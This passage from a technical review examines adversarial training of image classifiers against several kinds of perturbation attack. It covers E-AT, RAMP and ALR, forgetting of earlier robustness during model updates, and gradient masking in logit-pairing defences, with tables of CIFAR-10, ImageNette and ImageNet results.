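        x_far = search(a, x, goal = distance(h(x'), h(x)), steps = 1)

        total = mean loss(h(x_adv), y)
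                + 0.5 * mean distance(h(x_far), h(x))

        change the weights to reduce total, learning rate 0.001
        update err[a] with the share of x_adv that h mislabels

    test against every attack in known; save a checkpoint
```

For spatial and colour attacks, the second search keeps the attack's optimisation scheme but replaces the classification loss with the logit distance. It should start from a slightly altered image, because the distance is zero at the original image and has no usable gradient there.

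The penalty added between 0.6 and 1.1 hours to each error-weighted update on CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues also tested penalties in fine-tuning alone, on 144 pairs of initial and new attacks. ALR raised union accuracy for most pairs but usually lowered clean accuracy, while uniform noise lowered union accuracy for many pairs. A company that used a noise penalty for its first model should therefore switch to ALR for the updates.

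### Why l1 and l-infinity training also covers l2

Croce and Hein's method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), trains the model on l1 and l-infinity attacks but not on l2 attacks. Omitting l2 attacks is safe for a linear classifier when the l2 limit is small enough.

Suppose the correct class leads its rival by a margin of m, and the difference between their scores is linear in the pixel values with weights w. An l1 attacker gains most by putting the whole budget on the pixel value with the largest weight, and an l-infinity attacker by moving every value as far as possible. If neither can close the gap, then

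$$\epsilon_1 \max_i |w_i| \le m \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon_\infty \sum_i |w_i| \le m$$

An l2 attacker with budget ε₂ can reduce the lead by at most ε₂‖w‖₂. The sum of the squared weights can't exceed the largest weight times the sum of the weights, all taken as absolute values, so

$$\|w\|_2^2 \le \max_i |w_i| \, \sum_i |w_i| \le \frac{m^2}{\epsilon_1 \epsilon_\infty}$$

Therefore, no l2 change smaller than √(ε₁ε∞) can flip the label. With Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 limits of 12 for l1 and 8/255 for l-infinity, this bound is about 0.61, which is above the usual l2 limit of 0.5. They report 0.6178 for a slightly sharper version of the bound, but their formula gives 0.614. For a classifier of arbitrary shape, resisting both attacks guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.22.

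Neural networks aren't linear, so Croce and Hein tested the idea experimentally. They fine-tuned one network with several pairs of limits that all had the same product. Accuracy under l2 attacks stayed similar, as expected from the linear argument. They also found that MAX almost never chose the l2 attack when training on all three types.

A company that must defend against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks can save time with this shortcut, but it should still test against l2. The shortcut fails when the l2 limit is too large. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) raised that limit to 1.5, far above 0.61, and E-AT fine-tuning then reached 31.5% union accuracy, compared with 36.6% for MAX. The argument doesn't apply to StAdv, because a shifted image need not be a mixture of small l1 and l-infinity changes.

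### Three epochs on CIFAR-10, one on ImageNet

Croce and Hein started from a ResNet-18 with l-infinity robustness and fine-tuned it for three epochs with each method. The accuracies are percentages.

| Method | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | |
| Random draw (SAT) | 83.5 | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 | 161 |
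| AVG | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 479 |
| MAX | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 160 |

MSD runs a single search for all three distance bounds. At each step, it tries one move for each bound and keeps the one that raises the loss most. E-AT matched the union accuracy of MAX in about a third of the time. Its advantage over SAT seems to come from leaving out l2 rather than from weighting by error, since E-AT also reached 42.2% when it chose between the other two bounds with equal probability.

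Three epochs of fine-tuning were also enough for much larger networks. The union accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its l-infinity accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. However, an update this short needs a starting model that is already robust. Fine-tuning an undefended network with E-AT gave much lower clean and union accuracy, even after 15 epochs.

On ImageNet, Croce and Hein fine-tuned for one epoch. The union accuracy of XCiT-S, a small vision transformer, rose from 2.7% to 26.7%, while its clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. The union accuracy of an l-infinity-robust ResNet-50 rose from 0% to 21.7%, compared with 19.4% using SAT. One E-AT epoch took about 13.5 hours. At that speed, the ten-epoch schedule from the 2025 experiments would take more than five days, so a company with ImageNet-sized data and similar hardware would miss a two-day deadline.

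Croce and Hein also used higher learning rates than Dai and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, their rates started at 0.01 or 0.05 and dropped tenfold each epoch. The two papers differ in too many other ways to show which schedule is better. The company can compare both schedules on its tuning attacks before an emergency.

The study also tested networks trained from scratch on attacks beyond distance bounds. Against eight unfamiliar attacks, including patches, fog, snow and elastic changes, E-AT had 15.9% union accuracy, compared with 8.6% for the best network trained on a single distance bound and 8.0% for one with perceptual adversarial training. The eight attacks did not include StAdv or ReColor.

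### RAMP and later methods for several distance bounds

Jiang and Singh found that a single epoch of l1 fine-tuning removed much of the original robustness of a network trained against l-infinity attacks, and an epoch of E-AT also removed a good deal. Their method, RAMP, adds a loss term that penalizes differences between the network's outputs under the old and new attacks.

For each batch, the program runs both attacks and picks out the images that the network still labels correctly under the old attack. Suppose it gives the l-infinity version of a ship photograph an 80% probability of being a ship, and the l1 version only 30%. The extra term pulls the second set of class probabilities towards the first. It ignores images that the network already gets wrong under the old attack, since those answers aren't worth copying. The full loss is

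$$L = L_{\max} + \lambda\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

where L_max is the MAX loss over the two attacks, L_KL is the average KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and λ is 0.5 in fine-tuning. When there are three distance bounds, Jiang and Singh train on the two whose allowed sets have the largest volume. For training from scratch, they also mix in the parts of an ordinary training update that point in the same direction as the adversarial one.

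RAMP fine-tuning reached 53.3% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-70-16, compared with 51.6% for E-AT. On ImageNet with XCiT-S, it reached 29.1%, compared with 23.4% for E-AT, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. Much of the gain over E-AT may come from the MAX part of RAMP's loss, since RAMP beat plain MAX by only 0.1 and 0.3 points in the two fine-tuning experiments that used other attack limits and also tested plain MAX. RAMP takes more compute than E-AT but less than MAX.

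Jiang and Singh tested RAMP on six unfamiliar attacks, including fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic and JPEG. RAMP's union accuracy was 26.1%, compared with 24.4% for MAX and 21.9% for E-AT. The pairing term doesn't require distance bounds, so the company could pair l2 with StAdv, but the volume rule would no longer help it choose the pair.

Most newer work also concentrates on l1, l2 and l-infinity. *S2O* adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to the RAMP framework. It reports the best union accuracy at two sets of limits, but that experiment includes no other attack types. *Robust CurveMoE* sends each image to a combination of several expert networks. It reached 39.65% union accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 35.84% for MSD, again only for distance bounds. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) draws one distance bound per batch and compares optimisers.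 The company could also vary the optimiser without changing its list of attacks.

A 2025 bandit method by Wang and colleagues, whose attacks include fog and snow, learns which attacks are useful to train on. They object that drawing attacks based on error requires a lot of computation when there are many attack types. The computation per batch doesn't grow, but each attack gets fewer batches, so the update might need more epochs. With ten equally difficult attacks and 391 batches per epoch, each attack would get about 39 batches.

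Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, freeze a large pretrained network and attach small trainable modules, rather than retraining one shared set of weights. For each new attack, they add a router that sets how the modules are combined, and another network selects the router for each image. After a sequence of seven attacks on ImageNet, accuracy ranged from 60.7% to 64.1% across the attacks, compared with 54.8% to 57.7% for the best competing method. These results are weak evidence for a company facing StAdv, because the sequence consists mostly of different search procedures, such as PGD and Square Attack, and contains no spatial or colour attacks.

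### Choices that commonly go wrong

The most damaging mistake is to train only on the new attack. In *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing*, an ordinary network trained on three attacks in turn gradually lost its resistance to the earlier ones. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) reports substantial forgetting in every attack order tested, and more when the difficult attacks came first. Dai and colleagues found the same with new attack types, and point out that the defender can easily remedy this by continuing to run the old attacks during the update. This replay does not require an archive of old adversarial images.

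A weak training attack harms both fine-tuning and evaluation. Suppose StAdv can fool the network on 98% of images, but a badly tuned search succeeds on only 40%. The network then trains on images that are too easy, and sampling attacks by their error gives StAdv 57% of the batches instead of 77%. Evaluating checkpoints with the same search also makes them look more robust than they are. Some attack types need more steps than others. On ImageNet, Croce and Hein used 15 steps for l1 and 5 for l-infinity because the l1 search is harder. Before fine-tuning, the company should attack the deployed model with 10, 20 and 50 steps. If the error keeps rising substantially, ten steps are too few or the step size is wrong.

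The third common error is to choose the checkpoint by its accuracy on the new attack alone. In this invented example, that would select epoch 9:

| Checkpoint | StAdv | l2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 4 | 52% | 62% | 47% |
| Epoch 9 | 56% | 49% | 41% |

Epoch 4 is the better choice, since δ_known applies to the union. Dai and colleagues choose checkpoints by union accuracy for MAX. For methods that draw one attack per batch, they also draw attacks at random when evaluating, which is closer to average accuracy. The company should use union accuracy whatever rule it trained with, reject checkpoints that break the clean-error limit, and choose using images kept out of both training and the final test.

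Even a checkpoint with higher accuracy can fail under attack on images that the old model handled. *Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* describes this problem and proposes constraining fine-tuning so that the model stays robust on images where no attack had worked before. A simpler precaution is to count how many of those images each checkpoint now fails on. If two checkpoints have nearly the same union accuracy, the company can deploy the one with fewer new failures.

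## How much earlier robustness survives an update

Training a network to resist StAdv can remove much of its resistance to l2 attacks. Dai and colleagues measured this kind of loss on CIFAR-10 by updating l2-trained networks three times, first for StAdv, then for l-infinity and finally for ReColor. The results below are for two networks that were trained only on the newest attack at each update. One used ALR, the penalty on logit movement, from initial training onwards. Each pair of percentages gives the result without ALR first.

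| Latest attack learned | Clean | l2 | StAdv | l-infinity | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 91.17 / 89.43 | 69.70 / 69.84 | 2.08 / 48.23 | 28.41 / 34.00 | 44.94 / 65.46 |
| StAdv | 80.89 / 87.24 | 45.45 / 62.22 | 54.50 / 61.50 | 6.09 / 21.40 | 41.98 / 70.87 |
| l-infinity | 87.99 / 88.74 | 70.53 / 69.15 | 11.17 / 47.33 | 41.63 / 42.08 | 63.46 / 68.62 |
| ReColor | 90.41 / 90.45 | 66.47 / 61.58 | 3.93 / 25.77 | 29.60 / 27.43 | 69.03 / 69.26 |

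Without ALR, ten epochs on StAdv cut l2 accuracy by 24 points, and the l-infinity update then cut StAdv accuracy by 43 points. With ALR, the drops were 8 and 14 points. This protection did not last through the ReColor update, after which the ALR network's StAdv accuracy was 25.8%, about half of what it had been before the network trained on StAdv.

Lost robustness can also return. In the network without ALR, l2 accuracy rose from 45.5% to 70.5% during the l-infinity update, although that update included no l2 attacks. Both types change pixel values in place, so training on one helps against the other. In a sequence that began with l-infinity, accuracy under that attack fell from 51.4% to 25.3% over two updates, then recovered to 44.9% during the l2 update. A company that tested its model only at the end of a sequence would miss a temporary weakness that attackers could have exploited for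 months.

### What replay preserves

The next table shows how much replaying the old attacks helps, measured by union accuracy on CIFAR-10 over the attacks known at each point. Error-weighted replay draws one attack per batch, with probability proportional to its error.

| Update method | After StAdv | After l-infinity | After ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 41.05 | 7.95 | 2.49 |
| New attack only, with ALR | 55.04 | 36.66 | 19.20 |
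| Error-weighted replay | 48.13 | 28.96 | 29.44 |
| Error-weighted replay, with ALR | 55.83 | 35.68 | 34.92 |
| MAX | 51.32 | 35.18 | 36.02 |

After one update, ALR without replay did almost as well as ALR with it, but by the third update it was nearly 16 points behind. A company that expects more than one new attack therefore needs replay, whatever penalty it uses.

MAX had slightly higher final union accuracy than error-weighted replay with ALR, but its clean accuracy was four points lower, at 83.6%. Dai and colleagues didn't combine MAX with ALR in these sequences, so it is unclear whether combining them would give the benefits of both. They also tried penalising the features that enter the final layer instead of the logits. With this penalty and λ at 5, error-weighted replay reached 37.2% union accuracy, the highest of any ten-epoch method, but its clean accuracy was only 83.9%.

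Longer updates widened the gap between the methods. With 25 epochs per update instead of 10, final union accuracy rose from 34.9% to 36.8% for error-weighted replay with ALR and fell from 2.5% to 1.9% for training on the new attack alone.

The company's hypothetical policy limits union error on known attacks to 45% and clean error to 15%. After the StAdv update, both ALR networks would narrowly meet these limits, while the three networks without ALR would not. After the l-infinity update, the lowest union error is 63%, far above the limit. Networks trained from scratch on the same three attacks did no better, so forgetting earlier attacks is not the main cause of the failure. The company would have to accept a higher error rate or look for a different architecture or defence.

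Replay also does not preserve robustness to attacks that are still undiscovered. The first ALR network scored 34.0% under l-infinity attacks. Updating it for StAdv with error-weighted replay reduced this to 15.4%. If the l-infinity attack appeared next, the union error would be at least 84.6%, well above the 70% that the company allows during a grace period. Networks trained jointly on l2 and StAdv from the start scored only 11% to 17% under l-infinity, which suggests that training against StAdv causes the loss, whether that training happens in an update or from the start. The company should repeat its tests on held-out attacks after every update, because even the first update may remove the original model's robustness to unseen attacks.

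### Forgetting and trade-off

Some of the lost robustness is the price of resisting several attacks with one network. Networks trained jointly on the old and new attacks give an estimate of this price. They learn everything at once, so they have no earlier training to forget. For an old attack P, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{before}}(P) - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{joint}}(P)}_{\text{trade-off}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{joint}}(P) - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{after}}(P)}_{\text{forgetting}}$$

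On CIFAR-10, accuracy under l2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5% when the network trained on StAdv alone. A network trained jointly on both attacks with MAX scored 58.7%. The trade-off between resisting the two attacks therefore accounts for about 11 points of the loss, and forgetting accounts for about 13.

The following table gives the same calculation for the first update in all six sequences that Dai and colleagues ran. In each update, the network learned StAdv without replay or ALR. The joint networks used MAX. The last two columns are in percentage points.

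| Dataset | Old attack | Before | Joint | After | Trade-off | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 69.70 | 58.65 | 45.45 | 11.1 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 51.44 | 44.96 | 31.14 | 6.5 | 13.8 |
| ImageNette | l2 | 83.95 | 76.87 | 77.86 | 7.1 | −1.0 |
| ImageNette | l-infinity | 56.94 | 58.04 | 50.52 | −1.1 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | l2 | 41.65 | 33.82 | 18.29 | 7.8 | 15.5 |
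| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity | 27.61 | 22.80 | 15.43 | 4.8 | 7.4 |

Forgetting was substantial in five cases and absent in one, the ImageNette network that started with l2. Error-weighted replay removed nearly all of it on the two CIFAR datasets, where accuracy under the old attack was either higher than the joint network's or less than one point lower. On ImageNette, l-infinity accuracy with replay was 3.4 points lower than the joint network's.

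These figures depend on the choice of joint network. On CIFAR-10, a network trained jointly on l-infinity and StAdv with AVG scored 30.1% under l-infinity. That is slightly lower than the network trained on StAdv alone, so by this comparison there was no forgetting. Dai and colleagues state that training from scratch gives at least 40% here, but AVG falls below that in their own results. MAX, which trains directly on union loss, is the fairer comparison for a company with a limit on union error.

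Forgetting can also build up slowly despite replay. With error-weighted replay on CIFAR-10, StAdv accuracy fell from 54.3% after the first update to 48.1% and then 44.8% over the next two updates. The final figure was 7.5 points below the 52.3% scored by the network trained jointly on all four attacks with MAX. Updating with MAX kept StAdv accuracy between 56% and 59% throughout. Adding ALR to error-weighted replay reduced forgetting but also changed the balance between attacks. StAdv accuracy ended at 58.5%, higher than in any jointly trained network, while l-infinity accuracy was about five points lower than in the joint networks trained with MAX or AVG.

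### Why old attacks are easy to keep

In ordinary continual learning, a network learns a series of different tasks, such as recognising new groups of objects, and often can't revisit the earlier data. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) reports that such networks easily lose the robustness that a defence gave them on earlier data. Some methods store a small set of old images and train on them again. According to *Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner* (2025), adding adversarial training to these methods speeds up forgetting.

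The company has an easier problem, as Dai and colleagues note, because its photographs and labels stay the same and only the alterations change. To preserve an old attack, it needs to keep only the program that runs the attack and the official strength. It can then generate any number of altered images, each computed against the current weights.

*Defense without Forgetting* considers defenders who cannot keep earlier attack data, for example because of privacy rules. Its method, AIR, keeps a copy of the previous network. During an update, AIR trains the new network to give outputs similar to the old one's on noisy, cropped, rotated and blended versions of the newest adversarial images, which substitute for the missing earlier attacks.

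In one experiment, a CIFAR-10 network was trained on PGD and then on FGSM, a single-step version of PGD. Accuracy under PGD ended at 17.1% with ordinary adversarial training and 43.0% with AIR, about the same as the 42.6% from joint training. However, preserving robustness to PGD reduced accuracy under FGSM, which was eight points lower with AIR than with ordinary training.

Defenders who use replay should keep the original search and the original strength, because changing either can cause forgetting. PGD and FGSM search the same set of allowed images, so the network in this experiment was still training on the same attack type and lost robustness simply because the search became weaker. A company that switches to a faster search to meet a deadline could do the same damage. When a CIFAR-10 network learned a strong version of PGD and then a weak one, its accuracy under the strong version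 ended at 10.9%, compared with 36.6% for joint training.

### ALR on three datasets

The next table gives the final union accuracy over l2, StAdv, l-infinity and ReColor for all six sequences. When l-infinity came first, the order was l-infinity, StAdv, ReColor, l2. The columns marked ALR show models trained with the penalty both initially and in every update.

| Dataset | First attack | New attack only | New attack only, ALR | Error-weighted replay | Error-weighted replay, ALR | MAX |
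|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 2.49 | 19.20 | 29.44 | 34.92 | 36.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 15.78 | 24.19 | 37.23 | 38.24 | 41.48 |
| ImageNette | l2 | 22.55 | 35.62 | 36.31 | 42.62 | 41.40 |
| ImageNette | l-infinity | 50.29 | 42.96 | 50.55 | 51.95 | 54.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | l2 | 1.42 | 3.83 | 10.57 | 8.11 | 14.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity | 9.92 | 7.99 | 15.83 | 15.96 | 18.61 |

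With replay, ALR raised final union accuracy in five of the six sequences. The gain was 5 to 6 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette when l2 came first, but at most 1.4 points when l-infinity came first. Dai and colleagues reported one result for each setting and no measure of variation between runs, so the smallest gains could easily be due to chance.

ALR lowered final union accuracy only on CIFAR-100 with l2 as the first attack, from 10.6% to 8.1%. It was ahead by two to three percentage points after each of the first two updates. Then StAdv accuracy, already down from 26.6% to 16.7%, fell to 10.9% during the ReColor update. Accuracy under the other three attacks was higher with ALR than without it, so average accuracy was almost the same, at 27.2% and 27.4%.

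The ALR network lost robustness to StAdv even though it continued to train on that attack. One likely reason is that error-weighted replay samples attacks almost equally when the network resists all of them poorly. In the final test results, the network's error rates ranged from 57% under l2 to 89% under StAdv. Weighting by those rates would give StAdv about 31% of the batches, only slightly more than the 25% it would get from an equal four-way split. The MAX network ended with 27.0% accuracy under StAdv, compared with about 11% for the ALR network.

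ALR is riskier without replay. In the CIFAR-100 sequence that started with l-infinity, one update on StAdv alone left l-infinity accuracy at 15.4% without ALR and 3.8% with it. A 25-epoch version of the update with ALR gave 2.6%, so the low accuracy was probably not due to one unlucky run. The ALR network learned StAdv better, reaching 35.2% compared with 24.3% without ALR. During the update, the penalty limited only how far StAdv could move the logits, and neither part of the training loss included l-infinity attacks.

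On ImageNette, replay mattered less than on the CIFAR datasets. With l-infinity first, training only on the newest attack gave a final union accuracy of 50.3%, almost matching error-weighted replay without ALR. With l2 first, training only on l-infinity raised StAdv accuracy from 68.3% to 73.1%, but the ReColor update then reduced it to 54.7%. The company can't know in advance how much replay will matter on its dataset, and omitting it where it matters would severely reduce robustness to earlier attacks.

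### Which attack comes first

Every method in the table did better when l-infinity came first, on all three datasets. On ImageNette, training with MAX on the same four attacks gave 54.2% union accuracy when it began with l-infinity and 41.4% when it began with l2.

Most of this difference comes from accuracy under l-infinity attacks. The l2-trained ImageNette network started with 7.7% accuracy under these attacks and finished with 41.8%. The network first trained against l-infinity attacks started at 56.9% and finished at 55.1%. For both networks, final union accuracy was within one percentage point of l-infinity accuracy, so the other attacks added few failures.

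The l2-first network's deficit is therefore due to incomplete learning rather than forgetting. That network had ten epochs to learn l-infinity at a low learning rate, followed by ten more in which l-infinity was one of four attacks. Its l-infinity accuracy was 28.3% after the first of these updates and was still rising during the second. When each update lasted 25 epochs instead, it finished at 45.2%. Initial training on l-infinity lasted 100 epochs and began at a much higher learning rate. It also gave the l-infinity-first network 61% accuracy under StAdv before any update.

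The two sequences also differ in the order of their later attacks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the first attack. The order of the later attacks probably matters little in the l-infinity sequence with MAX, because union accuracy on ImageNette stayed at about 54% after every update.

If the company already knows several attacks before deployment, it should try training first against one that takes a long time to learn to resist, and for which training also gives some protection against others. L-infinity is a sensible first candidate. On CIFAR-10, however, the MAX network that started with l-infinity finished with 60.7% accuracy under l2, compared with 66.2% for the one that started with l2. Dai and colleagues tried only two of the 24 possible orders of these attacks and describe the best first attack as an open question.

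### Penalties used only during updates

In the six sequences, the ALR networks had both a better starting point and a penalty during updates. On CIFAR-10, the l2-trained ALR network already had 48% accuracy under StAdv, so it had much less to learn in the first update. This may partly explain why it kept more of its l2 robustness.

Dai and colleagues separated the two effects with 144 experiments on ImageNette, one for each pairing of twelve first attacks with twelve new ones. They trained each first model on one attack without a penalty, then fine-tuned it with error-weighted replay, once with a penalty and once without. In the twelve pairings of an attack with itself, the new version was meant to be stronger.

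ALR raised union accuracy for most pairs but usually lowered clean accuracy. The largest gain mentioned was 8.66 points, when a network trained on StAdv learned the kaleidoscope attack. A network trained on l2 gained 7.85 points when it learned the snow attack. These are the best results among many comparisons, so chance may have inflated them, and a defender should expect smaller gains.

The gains were mostly in accuracy under the new attack. Accuracy under the first attack rose for some pairs and fell for others, and it generally fell when the new attack was l-infinity. These results support ALR as a protection against forgetting less strongly than the CIFAR-10 sequence does. ALR often helps the network resist both attacks, but it doesn't reliably preserve robustness to the first.

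Variation regularization also helped, but less consistently. Penalties based on uniform or Gaussian noise generally lowered accuracy under both the first attack and the new one.

A longer experiment on CIFAR-10 supports using ALR during updates. Over 25 epochs of StAdv fine-tuning from an l2-trained network, clean loss fell with or without a penalty, but union loss fell with a penalty and rose without one. Union accuracy without a penalty was still higher after 25 epochs than after 10, so the rise in loss probably reflects greater confidence in wrong answers more than a larger number of them.

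### Later results

The conference version of the paper appeared in July 2025, and the code is public, but as of December 2026 no one seems to have independently replicated the six sequences or the 144 pairs. The evidence on StAdv and ReColor therefore comes from one team's experiments, which used two network architectures and small or simple datasets.

Later work confirms that updates can damage earlier robustness, but it mostly uses attacks that are more alike. In *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing*, Wang and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet against l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks in turn. Their method reached 38.2% union accuracy, compared with 36.9% for the best competing method and 29.3% for ordinary adversarial training with some protection against forgetting.

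The reported union accuracies may be too high, because for all seven methods they equal the accuracy under l1. For that to be correct, every image that survived the l1 attack would have to survive the other two as well, in every network. The reported figure is probably just the lowest of the three accuracies, in which case the true union accuracy could be lower. The comparison also lacks a jointly trained network, so it can't show whether robustness was lost through forgetting or through a trade-off between attack types.

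Even correct accuracy totals can hide losses on individual images. With error-weighted replay and ALR on CIFAR-10, l2 accuracy fell from 69.84% to 68.14% over three updates, a net loss of 170 images out of 10,000. Anywhere from 170 to 3,186 images could have resisted the l2 attack before the updates but not afterwards, because gains on other images would offset any losses beyond 170. *Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* warns about these new failures, and the totals from the six sequences don't show how common they are. In a face-recognition lock, they could make a particular person easy to impersonate after an update that looked harmless.

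## Checking that the measured robustness is real

Every robust accuracy in the 2025 experiments is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The gap is usually small if the loss changes smoothly as the image changes, but it can be very large if training has shaped the loss so that its gradient no longer leads to images that the network misclassifies. Researchers call this gradient masking, and a network with this problem passes the tests while remaining about as vulnerable as before.

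### A flat loss that hides a wrong answer

Suppose an attacker may change one pixel value in a photograph of a ship by up to 8 in either direction. The network's logit for "ship" is 2 higher than its logit for "airplane" as long as the change δ is 5 or less. Above 5, the lead shrinks by 1 for each further unit. With two classes, cross-entropy loss behaves as follows:

| δ | Lead of "ship" | Loss | Slope of the loss |
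|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 8 | −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The network classifies the image as "airplane" at δ = 8, which is within the limit. A gradient search that starts at δ = 0 misses this error because the slope there is zero, so the search never moves, no matter how many steps it runs, and the network appears robust.

Random starting points help here because 3 in 16 lie above 5, where the slope leads to the wrong answer. Ten random starts would all miss that region about 13% of the time. Finding the slope this way is harder with real images. If it appeared only when ten pixel values were all in such a range, about one random start in 19 million would find it. A better approach is to compute the gradient on a similar network without the flat stretch, use it to move δ to 8, and test the result on the first network.

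A bumpy loss causes similar trouble. The search climbs the nearest bump and stops, although larger steps might have carried it over.

Penalties on logit distance are particularly at risk of masking. ALR searches for the largest logit movement with a single step. In the example, the logits haven't moved after a step of 4 from the original image, so the penalty is zero, even though the network gives a wrong answer at 8. Training could therefore reduce the penalty by flattening the loss near the original image without correcting the wrong answer. The ten-step search in the adversarial part of the loss discourages this for the attack type used in training, but not for types the network has never trained on.

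### The failure of adversarial logit pairing

A similar penalty has failed before. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar logits to an original image and its attacked version. They reported that this raised accuracy under white-box PGD attacks on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. The original evaluation code used 20 PGD steps, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%. As in the original test, the attack had an l-infinity limit of 16/255 and tried to make the network give a particular wrong label. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

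Plots around test images showed that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier. Attacks needed more steps than on an ordinary network, but they still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result and said their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. The 0.6% figure is therefore firm evidence about the released network but only indirect evidence about the original claim.

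Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own networks and varied the attack's step size, number of steps and number of random restarts. The clearest failure was logit squeezing, a less computationally demanding method that penalises large logits. On MNIST, its accuracy was 70.6% under the default attack, 39.0% with more and larger steps, and 5.0% when the attack also used 10,000 random restarts.

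Their CIFAR-10 results bear more directly on ALR, because they include networks that combine logit pairing with full adversarial training:

| CIFAR-10 training | Default attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Logit pairing, clean classification loss | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 19.0% | 6.4% |

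Under the default attack, adding a pairing penalty to adversarial training seemed to improve robustness by three points. Under the strongest attack, this advantage disappeared, and on MNIST pairing did about two points worse than adversarial training alone. These tests used 1,000 images, too few to show that pairing did harm, but they show that a weak attack can make a penalty appear to improve robustness when it doesn't. Pairing without adversarial training did keep some robustness, but much less than claimed.

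*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) analyses logit pairing partly as a limit on the scale of the logits. Shrinking every logit brings the two lists closer together, and ALR allows the same shortcut.

### What AutoAttack confirms about ALR

ALR differs from the failed defence in two ways. The network that Engstrom and colleagues broke was trained to classify only clean images, and attacked images entered its training only through the pairing term. ALR is added to ordinary adversarial training, so the network also learns to classify attacked images correctly. The second difference is that Dai and colleagues measured l2 and l-infinity accuracy for their main results with the full AutoAttack, which includes a loss unaffected by logit scale and a search that uses no gradients. Either would probably have exposed masking as severe as that in the 2018 defence.

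These tests confirm part of the benefit against unforeseen attacks. Networks trained only on l2 attacks had the following accuracies under l-infinity attacks:

| Dataset | Without ALR | With ALR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.41% | 34.00% |
| ImageNette | 7.67% | 25.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.28% | 19.80% |

When networks trained on l-infinity attacks were tested against l2 attacks, however, ALR lowered accuracy by one to six points on all three datasets.

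The AutoAttack results also support the finding that ALR reduces forgetting of l2 attacks. After an update on StAdv alone, l2 accuracy was 62% with ALR and 45% without it, a gap far too large to come from small differences in the search.

### The weaker tests on StAdv and ReColor

The largest gains are on StAdv, where the evidence is weaker. Dai and colleagues used a 20-step search for StAdv and ReColor, the same number of steps that proved inadequate for logit pairing. Twenty steps may be enough here, but if ALR makes the loss harder to maximise, as pairing did, the search will miss more successful attacks on an ALR network than on an ordinary one, and the comparison will overstate ALR's benefit.

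The published figures are a reason to check the measured robustness. Three kinds of CIFAR-10 network appear in both the main results and the experiments that vary one setting at a time. Each table cell lists the main result first.

| Training | Clean | l2 | l-infinity | StAdv | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 91.17 / 91.08 | 69.70 / 70.02 | 28.41 / 29.38 | 2.08 / 0.79 | 44.94 / 33.69 |
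| l-infinity | 85.93 / 85.53 | 59.48 / 59.36 | 51.44 / 50.98 | 14.87 / 6.34 | 62.48 / 56.27 |
| l-infinity, ALR | 83.18 / 83.18 | 58.15 / 58.21 | 51.49 / 51.47 | 34.78 / 19.50 | 68.7 / 61.02 |

(The main results print 58.15% for ReColor in the last row, which repeats the l2 figure. The average printed beside it implies about 68.7%.)

The l2 and l-infinity accuracies agree to within a point, but the StAdv and ReColor accuracies are always lower in the second set, by up to 15 points. Differences between training runs would probably have gone in both directions, so it is more likely that the two sets used different settings for these two attacks, although the paper describes only one. The identical clean accuracy in the last row suggests that Dai and colleagues tested a single network twice. If they did, and both tests allowed changes of the same size, the network's true StAdv accuracy is at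 most 19.5%, and the search that produced the 34.8% figure missed successful attacks on many images.

ALR still helps in both sets, raising the l-infinity network's StAdv accuracy by 20 points in one and 13 in the other. The size of the benefit is still uncertain, especially for the l2-trained network that reached 48% StAdv accuracy with λ = 1. The second set only goes up to λ = 0.5, where the l2 network scored 17%, so the effect of λ can't be separated from the effect of the search.

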